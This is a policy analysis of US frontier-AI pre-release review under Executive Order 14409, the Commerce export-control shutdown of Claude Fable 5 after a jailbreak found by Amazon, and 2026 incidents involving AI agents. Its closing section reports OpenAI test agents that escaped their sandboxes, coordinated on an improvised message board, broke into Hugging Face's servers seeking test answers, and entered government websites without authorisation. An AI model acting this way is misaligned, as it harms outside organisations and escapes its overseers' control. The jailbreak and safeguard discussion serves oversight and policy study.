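Anthropic restricted access through Project Glasswing, a programme that at first admitted roughly 50 organisations, including cybersecurity vendors, large technology companies and parts of the US government. These organisations could look for flaws and fix them before attackers had a similar model. They probably had little time, since OpenAI also announced GPT-5.5-Cyber, a system with strong hacking abilities.

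Access within the government was uneven. The NSA and NASA were reportedly using Mythos Preview in April, but CISA, which defends civilian federal networks, reportedly still lacked it weeks after the release. Trump's ban on Anthropic's products doesn't fully explain this, because Judge Lin's injunction had already let civilian agencies use them again. CAISI's agreements with developers covered testing and research, and the government had no established procedure for deciding which agencies, hospitals or banks should get a dangerous model first.

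### From 90 days to 30

The White House improvised a policy over the next two months. Tom's Hardware reports that officials briefed Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on a possible executive order in the spring, and that an early draft would have made government review mandatory. On 20 May, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) described a later draft with sections on cybersecurity and "covered frontier models". Its measures fell far short of what the strongest advocates of regulation wanted. Axios also reported that the drafting had exposed how conflicted the administration was.

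That version would have given the government 90 days of early access. Trump was due to sign it on 21 May but backed out a few hours before the ceremony. He told reporters that he disliked parts of it and didn't want to endanger America's lead over China, according to Breaking Defense (2026). David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, had reportedly led the opposition to the draft.

Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June, with the period shortened from 90 days to 30. On the same day, Anthropic expanded access to Mythos from about 50 organisations to 200 (Mondaq, *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity*, 2026). Sacks called the shorter period a "game changer" because developers could cooperate without delaying their releases.

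He may be right. Developers already spend weeks testing a model before release, and the government could test it at the same time. A longer period also has a technical drawback, because developers often keep training a model until shortly before launch. The version agencies received 90 days early might differ considerably from the one customers used.

Thirty days is still a short time to fix problems found in testing. OpenAI made one fix to ChatGPT Agent in a day, but the UK AI Security Institute's work on OpenAI's safeguards before GPT-5 took about three months. In 30 days, agencies could run a fixed set of tests and perhaps check one round of repairs.

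### How section 3 divides the work

Section 3 of the order, as printed in the Federal Register, covers frontier models. It gave three bodies 60 days to design a voluntary framework for developers and a classified process for measuring models' hacking abilities.

| Task | Who does it | Who must be consulted |
|---|---|---|
| Design the classified tests and the voluntary framework | The Treasury, the NSA and CISA | The National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and NIST |
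| Make the "determination" about covered models | The director of the NSA | The National Cyber Director, the science adviser, the director of CISA and, where appropriate, others from the Pentagon |

The order doesn't name NIST in the second task, so it gives a small role to CAISI, the federal body with the most public experience in this work. The agencies may still involve CAISI, because the order allows them to coordinate with others.

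Under the framework, a developer can ask the government whether a model still under development counts as covered, give the government early access to a covered model, and work with the government to choose the trusted partners that will receive the model early. The agencies must protect the developer's intellectual property, guard against leaks by insiders, and accept limits on how they use the model.

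Under the last part of section 3, officials may not read the section as authority to create a mandatory licence, permit or approval for new AI models. This is narrower than a ban on licensing, because Congress could still pass a licensing law and another part of the order preserves any powers agencies have under existing laws. Those powers include export controls, which the Commerce Department used against Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 ten days later.

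Section 3 contains very little about repairing a model. The agencies are to share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", but the order sets no standard that a model must meet and requires no response to a bad result. The classified tests measure how well a model can hack, not how well its safeguards stop a criminal from using that ability, so the agencies could carry them out perfectly and never discover a fault in a model. Whether the agencies look for faults depends on the framework they wrote afterwards.

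### When the 30 days begin

The government can have access to a covered model for up to 30 days before the developer plans to release it to *other* trusted partners. The word "other" suggests that the government counts as the first trusted partner. Some reports misstate when this period ends. JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models*, for example, puts the access 30 days before public release.

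A hypothetical model's release schedule illustrates the difference. Its developer wants to release it to trusted partners on 1 October 2027 and to the public on 1 November.

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| August | The developer asks whether the model is covered, and the government answers |
| 1 September | The 30-day period can begin |
| 1 October | Trusted partners, such as banks and power companies, receive the model |
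| October | The partners use it to find and repair flaws in their systems |
| 1 November | The developer releases the model to the public |

If the 30 days ended at the public release, the government could first see the model on 2 October, a day after the banks did. Under the abandoned 90-day period, it could have seen the model as early as 3 July.

The 30 days are a maximum, so the agencies could finish in a week. They also cannot use the order to delay a launch. Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) reports that the framework gives the government no authority to approve or block one.

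The order also sets no deadline for answering the developer's question in August, so a slow answer could delay the start of the 30 days. It doesn't require a minimum time between release to partners and release to the public. A developer could give a hospital the model on Monday and everyone else the model on Tuesday, leaving the hospital almost no time to repair anything. If a developer releases a model to the public without first releasing it to partners, the order doesn't specify when the government's access should end.

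### The framework that the White House did not publish

The government was influencing releases before the framework existed. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) describes an informal process during June and July, with no published criteria or fixed timelines. OpenAI limited access to GPT-5.6 for two weeks in this period, and nobody published the reasons for choosing which organisations could use frontier models early.

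The White House finished the framework by the 1 August deadline. An official confirmed this on 3 August but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had commented on a draft, according to *Bijela kuća dovršila okvir za nadzor najnaprednijeg AI-ja*, an article on the Croatian news site tportal that cites Axios' coverage. But they apparently had not seen the details of the final version before the White House briefed companies on 4 August, according to Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*.

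Semafor's sources expected the framework to resemble the evaluations already under way. If it did, developers with CAISI agreements would have little to change. Companies that were not briefed had a harder decision, because they would have to choose whether to join without knowing the terms.

The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that neither the government nor the companies had to release the results of a review or disclose that one had taken place. The framework was also unpublished on 13 October, according to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), and the White House does not appear to have released it since.

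Conner lists several things that outsiders still don't know, including whether the framework stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. A rule that kept new models away from the UK's AI Security Institute could leave more faults undiscovered, because the institute has a better public record of finding weaknesses in American models than CAISI does.

GPT-6 Astra is the only model publicly known to have been submitted since August. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in early September that the company had put Astra through review and called the process "productive". CBS News does not report any faults the reviewers found or changes OpenAI made. Altman also spoke of working with "the safety institutes", so CAISI may have done much of the testing. It is unclear whether Google submitted Gemini 4 Argon, its newest frontier model.

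### How much of this has to be secret?

There are good reasons to keep the tests themselves secret. Models can learn published questions, and a realistic hacking test may also reveal which weaknesses the NSA knows about in systems that people still use.

These reasons apply much less to the rest of the framework, such as its timetable, the rules for protecting a developer's model and the list of agencies that receive results. A White House official told Axios that the administration would not necessarily publish something just because it was unclassified. This suggests that officials chose to withhold at least part of the document even though they could legally have released it.

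De Mooy accepts that the government should review dangerous models before release, but she wants it to publish the threshold for review. She compares AI models with encryption and computer hardware, which the government has controlled for decades. Exporters could look up the encryption key length or processor speed that triggered the rules, while officials kept their assessment methods classified. For AI, she suggests a public measure of computing power or capability so that developers know when to expect a review.

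The comparison is helpful but imperfect, because an engineer can read the length of an encryption key from the design, while nobody knows how well a model can hack until someone tests it. Computing power is easy to measure, but a threshold based on it would miss a small, very well-trained model. A written description might work better. For example, the government could announce that it will review any model that can break into a well-defended company network without human help. Developers could test for that themselves, even if they never saw the NSA's test.

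Secrecy causes a more direct problem when testers find a fault, because a developer that learns only that its model scored above a threshold doesn't know what to fix. The NSA could describe the kind of request that got past a safeguard without revealing the target or the technique, following the example of the NNSA's list of nuclear indicators. The order permits this, but outsiders can't tell whether it happens.

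The secrecy may also favour large companies. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that a coalition of groups from the left and right wants the framework published, and that the White House largely left open-source developers out of its preview. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil-liberties group, also asked for the framework's release. Officials told developers in August that the tests would not cover open-weight models, so many open-source companies may have nothing to submit. But a small company that was not at the briefing would have to trust that this is true.

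Nobody outside the government can easily check the classified results against unclassified ones either. The Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) reported in November that CAISI had stopped publishing its research and that members of Congress had been asking why since August.

### Does the NSA set the threshold and apply it?

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) makes the most detailed case for changing section 3. It objects that the director of the NSA both sets the standard for a covered model and decides which models meet it, with no outside review to catch mistakes.

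The order does not make clear what the director of the NSA decides. It first directs the Treasury, the NSA and CISA to determine the threshold together, then gives "such a determination" to the director of the NSA. If this phrase means the decision about an individual model, the three bodies set the threshold together and the NSA has the final word on each model. If it means the threshold, the NSA has the final word on that, and the order does not specify who decides on individual models, mentioning only "the Federal Government". Tom's Hardware takes the second reading, with the NSA setting the threshold.

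The first reading seems more sensible, because the order would otherwise assign the threshold twice. On that reading, the Federation's objection is somewhat overstated but still has merit. The Treasury is unlikely to overrule the NSA on a technical question about hacking, so the NSA probably has the most influence over the threshold too.

Many regulators both write and apply their own standards, usually without controversy, but most have to publish those standards, and companies can challenge their decisions in court. The order's threshold is classified, and the order creates no rights that a company could enforce against the government. The strongest reply to the Federation is that the decision has little legal effect, because a developer can decline to hand over a model that the NSA wrongly labels as covered.

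The NSA also has its own interest in these models, because a model that finds unknown software flaws would be useful for spying. The order requires limits on what agencies do with a developer's model, but those limits are presumably in the unpublished framework. Customers therefore can't judge whether the limits are adequate, though a developer that has read them may be satisfied.

### The proposal for independent assessors

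As a remedy, the Federation of American Scientists proposed in October 2026 that the Pentagon appoint federally funded research and development centres to check the evaluations. These centres do long-term research for the government, often on secret subjects. The Federation's candidates are a MITRE security centre, a computing centre at the Institute for Defense Analyses, MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. Federal agencies would still make the final decision about each model. The government already uses a similar arrangement for cloud computing, where outside assessors examine a service and officials then decide whether to authorise it.

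These centres have advantages over a commercial tester. Their agreements with the government restrict outside work, so they do not depend on money from AI developers and have no stake in whether a model counts as covered. They also have secure buildings, suitable staff and existing Pentagon contracts. For these reasons, the Federation considers the time and money needed for another layer of review manageable.

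A second assessor could reduce the chance of placing a model on the wrong side of the threshold. Suppose the threshold were 60% correct on a test of 100 hacking tasks. A model that could solve 55% of such tasks on average would still reach the threshold by chance about 18% of the time, and a model that could solve 65% would fall short about 12.5% of the time. If the second assessor added another 100 tasks of the same kind and the agencies combined the results, these error rates would fall to about 9% and 6%.

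The NSA could get the same improvement by writing another 100 tasks itself. An outside assessor would be more useful for finding mistakes that the NSA didn't know it had made. For example, a task might be impossible to solve, or a faulty setup might stop the model from using its tools. The faulty setup would make the model look safer than it was, but an outside assessor who reread the test records might notice it.

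The centres are more independent of the developers than of the government. They already work with the agencies that run the tests, and the NSA is part of the Pentagon, which would appoint the centres. A centre that depends on Pentagon contracts could be reluctant to report a serious mistake by the NSA. Its findings would probably also be classified, so the public would have to trust two secret assessments instead of one. The proposal would make the tests more accurate but would do less to increase public confidence in them.

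The 30-day limit is another difficulty. If the assessor needed ten days to repeat the important tests, the agencies would have 20 days for everything else. The assessor could save time by checking the method once, before any model arrived, and then examining only results close to the threshold.

Anthropic has suggested a different kind of outside evaluator. Under a draft bill it shared with members of Congress, evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would regularly review each large developer and its models, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). They would have 72 hours to tell the department about an imminent and serious danger, and the department could then ask a federal judge to halt the model. The Federation's assessors would check whether the NSA had classified a model correctly, while Anthropic's would look for problems at the developer.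 Anthropic's approach is more obviously connected to fixing models, although the bill is only an early private draft.

### Choosing the trusted partners

The order contains no criteria for choosing trusted partners. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, told The Register that officials could use the choice against companies in conflict with the administration. The Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic makes this fear plausible. A bank that criticised the president could be left out while its competitors got a month to search their systems with the best available model.

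The order provides some protection against this. Developers "collaborate" with the government on the selection, so officials do not choose alone, and a developer that disliked the government's list could leave the framework. In the order, Trump also told CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get access to such models where appropriate. This gives some idea of who should benefit, although a small hospital may not have anyone who can run the model or fix the problems it finds.

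Exclusion most harms organisations that rely on their own unusual software, including many operators of old industrial equipment. If a trusted partner finds a flaw in a common web browser and reports it, the browser's maker can send the fix to everyone. But a bank gets no such help with its own payment system, because nobody else is looking for flaws in it.

The Federation of American Scientists wants NIST to consult the NSA and CISA and then publish criteria based on what an organisation does. Suitable criteria might include how many people depend on the organisation's services, whether it can repair flaws quickly and whether it can keep the model from being stolen. Publishing them would reveal almost nothing useful to an attacker. This looks like the easiest to make of the changes critics have proposed to the framework.

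### Cyber capability as the only trigger

Only a model's hacking ability can make it a covered frontier model. A model that was mediocre at hacking would fall outside the category even if it often made serious mistakes in ordinary work or gave excellent advice on growing a pathogen. According to CBS News, Anthropic said in September that it had stopped several possible attempts by scientists to use Claude for research that could have led to biological weapons.

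The administration had some reason to begin with hacking. Mythos Preview had just shown what a model could do in this area, and the agencies that run the tests have decades of experience in it. CAISI already examines biological and chemical risks under its own agreements. A single trigger also keeps the number of reviews low, which helps because the order provided no new money. The Congressional Research Service notes that the order does not make clear what resources and roles the agencies need to develop the tests.

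The narrow trigger may leave fewer gaps than it seems to. The models that are best at hacking tend to be among the best at most other things, so a cyber threshold would probably cover many models that deserve attention for other reasons. Once the government has access to a covered model, the order doesn't restrict it to cyber tests. The three agencies could bring in biologists from elsewhere in the government, if the framework allows it and the developer agrees. But an AI system built specifically for biology could be dangerous without any hacking ability, and section 3 wouldn't cover it.

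### Developers who decline

The Congressional Research Service warns of gaps if major developers refuse to take part. They would have reasons to refuse, since taking part could cause delays and bring probing questions about their models' design, training data and the results of their own red-teaming.

Large American developers have still had good reasons to cooperate. The Business Software Alliance, a trade group whose members include major AI developers, welcomed the voluntary approach, according to TechTarget's *Trump AI order targets frontier model prerelease review* (2026). A company with a new model also benefits if the NSA finds a serious danger before criminals do. De Mooy's less friendly explanation is that companies have probably calculated that resisting the government would hurt them more than complying.

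The largest gap is likely to be in the testing of Chinese and open-weight models. Chinese developers have little reason to give the NSA an unreleased model, and the tests exclude open-weight models even when an American company makes them. The government can do least about these models after release. The models it does test before release are closed ones such as GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI can correct or withdraw at any time.

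Conner calls the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system, although section 3 gives no one the power to refuse permission, as a licensing authority could. But *License To Model* describes a voluntary framework backed by the threat of export controls, which is closer to how a cautious developer would see it. A company that ignored the framework would break no rule in the order, but it would have to consider what the Commerce Department might do after the launch.

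## The export-control order against Claude Fable 5

On 12 June 2026, ten days after President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to let foreign nationals use its two newest models. Anthropic could not tell which of its users were foreign, so it switched the models off for everyone. Claude Fable 5 returned 19 days later with a new safeguard. The order probably sped up that fix, but it is much less clear that the government needed a shutdown to get it.

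| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to selected partners |
| 12 June | Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter arrives at 5:21 p.m., and Anthropic disables both models for all customers |
| 26 June | Lutnick lets more than 100 US institutions use Mythos 5 again |
| 30 June | Lutnick lifts the controls on both models |
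| 1 July | Anthropic restores Fable 5 worldwide |

### From launch to shutdown

According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 only to a few Project Glasswing partners. Fable 5 has classifiers meant to block requests for help with hacking.

The government knew that Fable 5 was coming. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* says that the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and private testers attacked the safeguards for thousands of hours in total before the launch, and that none of them found a universal jailbreak. A person close to Anthropic said that the government had approved the release, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). The source in Axios'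 *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) said only that officials had received several notices of the launch and did not object.

Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, then found a way past some of Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent about it on 11 June, Fortune (2026) reports. He also said that the hacking abilities of every frontier model worried him. At least five more companies called senior officials that evening and the next morning. Senior officials spent about 24 hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily, according to NDTV's *Inside 24-Hour Talks That Led White House To Act*. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that the problem was limited and specific, and Lutnick then sent his letter.

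### How using a model can count as an export

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department require licences for exports of sensitive goods, software and technology. Technology here means information needed to develop, make or use something. If a company in Seattle shows a controlled blueprint to a Canadian engineer in its own office, the law treats this as an export to Canada, which lawyers call a "deemed export".

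Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which privately notifies one company that it now needs a licence for a particular transaction. The department has regularly used such letters to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026). They usually concern particular buyers, but this one covered every foreign national, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. It also threatened criminal and civil penalties.

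Anthropic says it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. A payment card from an American bank doesn't show that its owner is American, and one company account may serve staff from many countries. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) adds that many people reach a model indirectly, through coding or sales tools that their employers have connected to it. A check that was 99.9% accurate would still misclassify 1,000 of every million users, and each foreign national it let through could have been a violation. The order took effect immediately, so Anthropic had no time to build a check.

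It is doubtful that the department had the authority to issue the order. In June, Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, distinguished three things that the government might be controlling:

- **The weights.** These fit export law best, because they are the technology itself. But customers never receive them, so a control on the weights would affect only foreign employees of Anthropic who can reach them.
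- **The answers.** An answer that helps someone build a controlled hacking tool might itself count as technology. The letter didn't name any such tool, however, and it restricted the models rather than particular answers.
- **Access to the running model.** This is what the order actually stopped, and it is the hardest to call an export.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export-control office, had previously taken the opposite view, that using software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code changes hands. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites three BIS opinions that reach this conclusion, from 2009, 2011 and 2014. The House of Representatives passed a bill in January 2026 to bring remote access under export control, which suggests that existing law did not already cover it.

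The government's best reply is that people can copy a model by using it. In distillation, a rival sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic has accused Chinese companies of doing this. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* compares distillation with reconstructing a program's source code from the version that computers run. Such reconstruction is also possible, though laborious, but the rules on deemed exports still exempt the version that computers run. The comparison makes the government's case look weak, although a court might give more weight to how well distillation works.

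The letter also relied on a rule about foreign military intelligence that applies to particular countries, such as China and Russia, but the letter's restrictions applied to users from any country. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, arguing that the department had exceeded its powers. It is unclear whether the court ruled on this before or after the controls ended.

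### Which office could approve a release?

Anthropic says it had worked for ten weeks with the National Cyber Director's office, the White House science office, the Treasury, the Commerce Department and national-security agencies. If one of them approved Fable 5, its approval did not bind the others. Companies took their concerns to the Treasury and other offices, but the authority to impose export controls belonged to BIS, which usually deals with chips and machinery.

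In July Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, told a House committee that the order had not gone through an interagency review and didn't need one. According to S&P Global (2026), he said the order was based on the government's evaluation of the risks and not on a phone call. When members asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he said this was CAISI's responsibility. It is unclear whether CAISI examined the Amazon jailbreak before Lutnick signed the letter or only after.

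Anthropic couldn't know whose standard its safeguards had to meet. The voluntary framework that might have settled this was still two months from completion.

### Two accounts of the same jailbreak

Tom's Hardware's *Trump adviser David Sacks says Anthropic refused to fix Fable 5 jailbreak* reports that Sacks, the White House adviser, gave the administration's version of events on X the day after the order.

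| Question | The government | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| How serious was the jailbreak? | It gave users of a consumer model the "operability of a cyber weapon" | It was narrow and revealed only minor flaws that other public models could also find |
| Could Anthropic have avoided the order? | Yes, but Amodei refused to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model | Officials had offered only verbal evidence, and the letter gave no details of the concern |
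| Was the order reasonable? | Sacks called it a reluctant step, and wanted it lifted once Anthropic made the fix | It was out of proportion, and the same standard would halt nearly all new models |

The letter did give a general reason, the risk that foreign military intelligence services would get the models. But it offered no evidence that the jailbreak made this likely, so Anthropic's complaint about missing details seems fair.

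Anthropic also has the better evidence on severity. It gave the tasks in Amazon's report to other models, and several less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, found the same vulnerabilities. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a vulnerability, and all eight models that Anthropic names, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could do the same. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting the company.

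These comparisons call for caution because Anthropic ran them itself, and in its 12 June statement it mentioned only the discovery of flaws, not the exploit code. More importantly, a demonstration shows only the minimum a jailbreak can do. A technique that produced something harmless for Amazon's researchers might have produced something worse for a criminal who kept trying. Anthropic says the technique exposed none of the model's unusual hacking abilities, but officials had about a day to decide whether to believe this.

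The jailbreak doesn't explain why the order covered Mythos 5, which already had fewer safeguards. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reports another worry, that Anthropic had given Mythos to partners too closely linked to China, reportedly including a South Korean telecommunications company. Export controls suit that problem much better than they suit a jailbreak, since the problem is who receives the model, and changing Fable 5's classifiers wouldn't solve it.

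Some observers suspected that the administration was punishing Anthropic for its quarrel with the Pentagon. Secretary of War Pete Hegseth's public delight at the order and the lack of similar controls on comparable models encouraged this suspicion. But two weeks later the government also held back a model made by Anthropic's main competitor, which suggests that its worry about hacking was real.

### What "over 99%" counts

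Anthropic's technical staff met officials almost every day after the order. The company worked with the government to train a new classifier meant to block the behaviour described in Amazon's report. When the classifier blocks a request, Fable 5 notifies the user and passes the request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8.

Anthropic says the new classifier blocks "the specific technique described in the Amazon report" in over 99% of cases. That figure covers only this technique, not other jailbreaks or dangerous requests in general. Anthropic doesn't say how many attempts it tested or how much it varied the wording.

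Even for this technique, a 99% block rate alone would not stop a patient attacker. If 1% of attempts got through and each attempt were independent, someone who tried 100 times would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Anthropic says what gets through isn't detailed enough to help an attacker. It also keeps customers' data for 30 days to spot repeated attempts.

The choice of Opus 4.8 as a fallback is odd, because it was one of the models that could do everything described in Amazon's report. If the behaviour was dangerous, the fix may only have moved it to another model, and if it was harmless, as Anthropic maintains, the fix did little to improve security.

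Anthropic deliberately makes its classifiers block many requests that are probably harmless, so that fewer dangerous ones get through. It places the Amazon jailbreak within this safety margin. Finding a flaw in a program is probably harmless. Writing exploit code is less clearly so, though defenders also write it to prove that a flaw is real. The new classifier widens the margin and wrongly blocks more ordinary coding and debugging. Anthropic promised to reduce these errors but didn't say how common they were, so customers can't tell how much everyday reliability they lost.

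CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards. Anthropic says the centre's researchers agree that the safeguards are "extraordinarily strong", but CAISI does not appear to have published its own verdict. If the praise covers the old safeguards too, as it seems to, the government's own testers thought highly of safeguards that the order had treated as inadequate, though they may have meant that these were strong overall despite one gap.

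### The terms of the settlement

Lutnick restored Mythos 5 first, although it has fewer safeguards than Fable 5. This made sense because he could limit access to a list of approved organisations. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that he kept the right to change the list at any time. His letter of 30 June then lifted the controls on both models. Frenkel and Swanson's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's most powerful AI models* reports that he wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on standards for current and future models, and report malicious activity.

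Anthropic described its commitments in more detail. It will give officials expanded early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards, with its own staff working beside the testers. It will tell the government about significant jailbreaks and share the safeguards it builds in response. It also promised computing power for government research, advance copies of its reports on attackers, and participation in the clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities.

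Some of these commitments continue what Anthropic was already doing. The promise to report jailbreaks quickly looks more useful, because this dispute began with a fault that officials learned of from another company. But Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) notes that the specific terms have not been disclosed. The department can reimpose the controls if circumstances change or Anthropic breaks its commitments, and the letter provides no criteria, hearing or appeal.

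Anthropic also began drafting a common scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It has four criteria:

- how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond tools that are already available
- how many kinds of attack it works for
- how little effort it takes to turn into a real attack
- how easily someone could find or obtain it.

Going by Anthropic's evidence, the Amazon jailbreak would score low on the first. An agreed scale would have let officials and the company discuss the jailbreak more precisely than by debating whether it was "narrow". But developers would be writing the scale used to grade their own faults, so a body such as CAISI should check the scores.

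### The request to OpenAI

The White House handled OpenAI's GPT-5.6 differently. It asked the company to limit the release to a small number of approved partners, according to *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026). OpenAI, which had already shown the government what the model could do, agreed. The limited release began on 26 June, the day Mythos 5 became partly available again.

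OpenAI called this a short-term step and said such a process should not become the "long-term default". Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in a post that it "isn't quite the process that we think is optimal" (quoted in Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*).

The request did far less damage than the order, because it delayed customers' access to GPT-5.6 but did not take away a model they were already using. However, a company that receives an informal request has no formal decision to challenge in court.

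The comparison is also weaker evidence for voluntary cooperation than it seems, because OpenAI agreed two weeks after the government had shut down a competitor's model and could reasonably have feared the same treatment. Kessler later told Congress that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the path in the June executive order. There is also no public evidence that officials found a fault in GPT-5.6 or that OpenAI fixed one during the delay.

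### Did the repair require a shutdown?

The case for coercion is that Anthropic saw little to fix on 12 June but had fixed the problem by 30 June. Government testers had earlier persuaded Anthropic to redesign its safeguards and OpenAI to patch ChatGPT Agent without any threat, but in those cases the developers agreed that the faults mattered. The order gave the government a way to get a fault fixed when the developer disagreed about its importance, and voluntary testing offers no obvious way to do that.

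Anthropic had only about a day of talks before the letter. If the order had given it the written evidence and a week to respond, Anthropic might have produced the same classifier without customers losing access. The shutdown also took Mythos 5 away from defenders who were using it to find flaws. If Anthropic is right about the severity of the jailbreak, the order caused a lot of disruption to close a small gap.

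Several kinds of evidence would help to settle the matter:

- **A record of the talks on 11 and 12 June.** If officials gave Anthropic the evidence and enough time for a repair, and Amodei refused, the case for coercion is strong. If they asked only for withdrawal, Anthropic never had the chance to make a quick repair.
- **The dates of the work on the classifier.** If Anthropic began it before the letter arrived, the order cannot have prompted it. If Anthropic finished within a few days, most of the shutdown went on negotiation.
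- **CAISI's test results.** The same attacks on the old safeguards, the new ones and a competitor's model would show how much the repair achieved and whether Fable 5 was unusually weak.
- **Repair times for similar jailbreaks.** Anthropic has since opened a programme for outside researchers to report them. If it fixes comparable ones within days and without an order, the shutdown was probably unnecessary.

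On 18 June, four members of Congress, two from each party, asked Lutnick when officials first raised their concern, whether Anthropic had a chance to fix the problem, and which technical evaluations supported the order. The Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026) requested answers by 26 June. It is unclear whether Lutnick replied.

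## The 2026 agent break-ins and the sharing of failure reports

The dispute over Claude Fable 5 began with a fault that officials learned of from Amazon, not Anthropic. A month later, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. By the end of September it was clear that agents from several developers had entered or probed other organisations' systems, including government websites. OpenAI often learned late what its agents had done, and the affected governments learned even later.

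### The Hugging Face break-in

OpenAI had reduced the agents' safeguards to measure what they could do in a hacking test. The test ran in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers meant to limit what a model can affect. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents got onto the internet anyway, shared discoveries on a message board they had improvised, and from 11 July broke into Hugging Face's servers, apparently looking for the test's answers. They obtained a limited amount of private data.

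Nobody had told the agents to do this, and at least one noted during the attack that the action was "arguably unauthorized". OpenAI partly blames the attack on tasks that may have had no solution. Its models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and those 198 included 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. Many agents had already obtained the right answer by cheating but kept attacking because they thought the grader would also check their method. OpenAI's grader did not check it, so these agents gained nothing from the break-in.

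OpenAI could have caught the problem much earlier. The first message dates from 12 May, and later that month an internal team saw agents posting messages and using the internet without permission. When the agents caused an outage in early July, the people handling it did not know how important the message board was. They rebuilt the damaged system and restarted the hacking tests, and by 8 July the agents had a new board. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several such warnings. A legal duty to tell the government on 5 July might have achieved little, because the people handling the outage did not yet understand what they would be reporting.

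Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself. On 16 July it published a notice saying that it had reported the attack to law enforcement, though it did not yet know who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI's security alert came on 19 July. OpenAI connected the two events the next day and disclosed its role on 21 July in *OpenAI and Hugging Face partner to address security incident during model evaluation* (OpenAI, 2026).

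That was quick, but Hugging Face had already disclosed the attack and the police had received a complaint. The cases that nobody else had noticed are a better test of how soon a developer reports its own failures.

### Who told whom, and when

| Event (2026) | Discovery | Notice to the government concerned | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic models enter three organisations during tests, from April | Unclear | Unclear | 30 July, by Anthropic |
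| OpenAI agents fill a German wiki with messages | By June, according to outside researchers | Unclear | 4 September, by outside researchers |
| An OpenAI agent enters an Australian Medicare statistics site, 18 June | Apparently August | 10 September | Week of 21 September |
| OpenAI agents enter Hugging Face, from 11 July | By 16 July by Hugging Face; 20 July by OpenAI | By 16 July, from Hugging Face to law enforcement | 16 July by Hugging Face; 21 July by OpenAI |
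| OpenAI agents use US securities and census sites in unexpected ways, summer | During OpenAI's review after the July attack | "In recent weeks", as of 25 September | 25 September |
| An agent, apparently OpenAI's, tries to hack a US Education Department site, summer | Unclear | Unclear | 25 September |

The Australian case has the best-documented delay in disclosure. Metz, Stone and Bleiberg report in *OpenAI's models accessed US govt websites including US census and SEC data* that, according to Prime Minister Anthony Albanese, on 18 June OpenAI's technology entered a government website for healthcare statistics. The Insider's Russian article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI атаковали сайт Минобразования США* reports that the agent got around access restrictions and that OpenAI told Australia only on 10 September, 84 days later. OpenAI found no sign that the agent had reached patients' records.

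If OpenAI found the intrusion in August, it went unnoticed for 44 to 74 of those 84 days, and OpenAI then took 10 to 40 days to tell Australia. A 72-hour deadline counted from discovery would have removed most of the reporting delay but would not have helped OpenAI find the intrusion sooner. Better monitoring would have saved more time than faster reporting, although even 10 days is a long time to leave a government unaware of an intrusion into its website.

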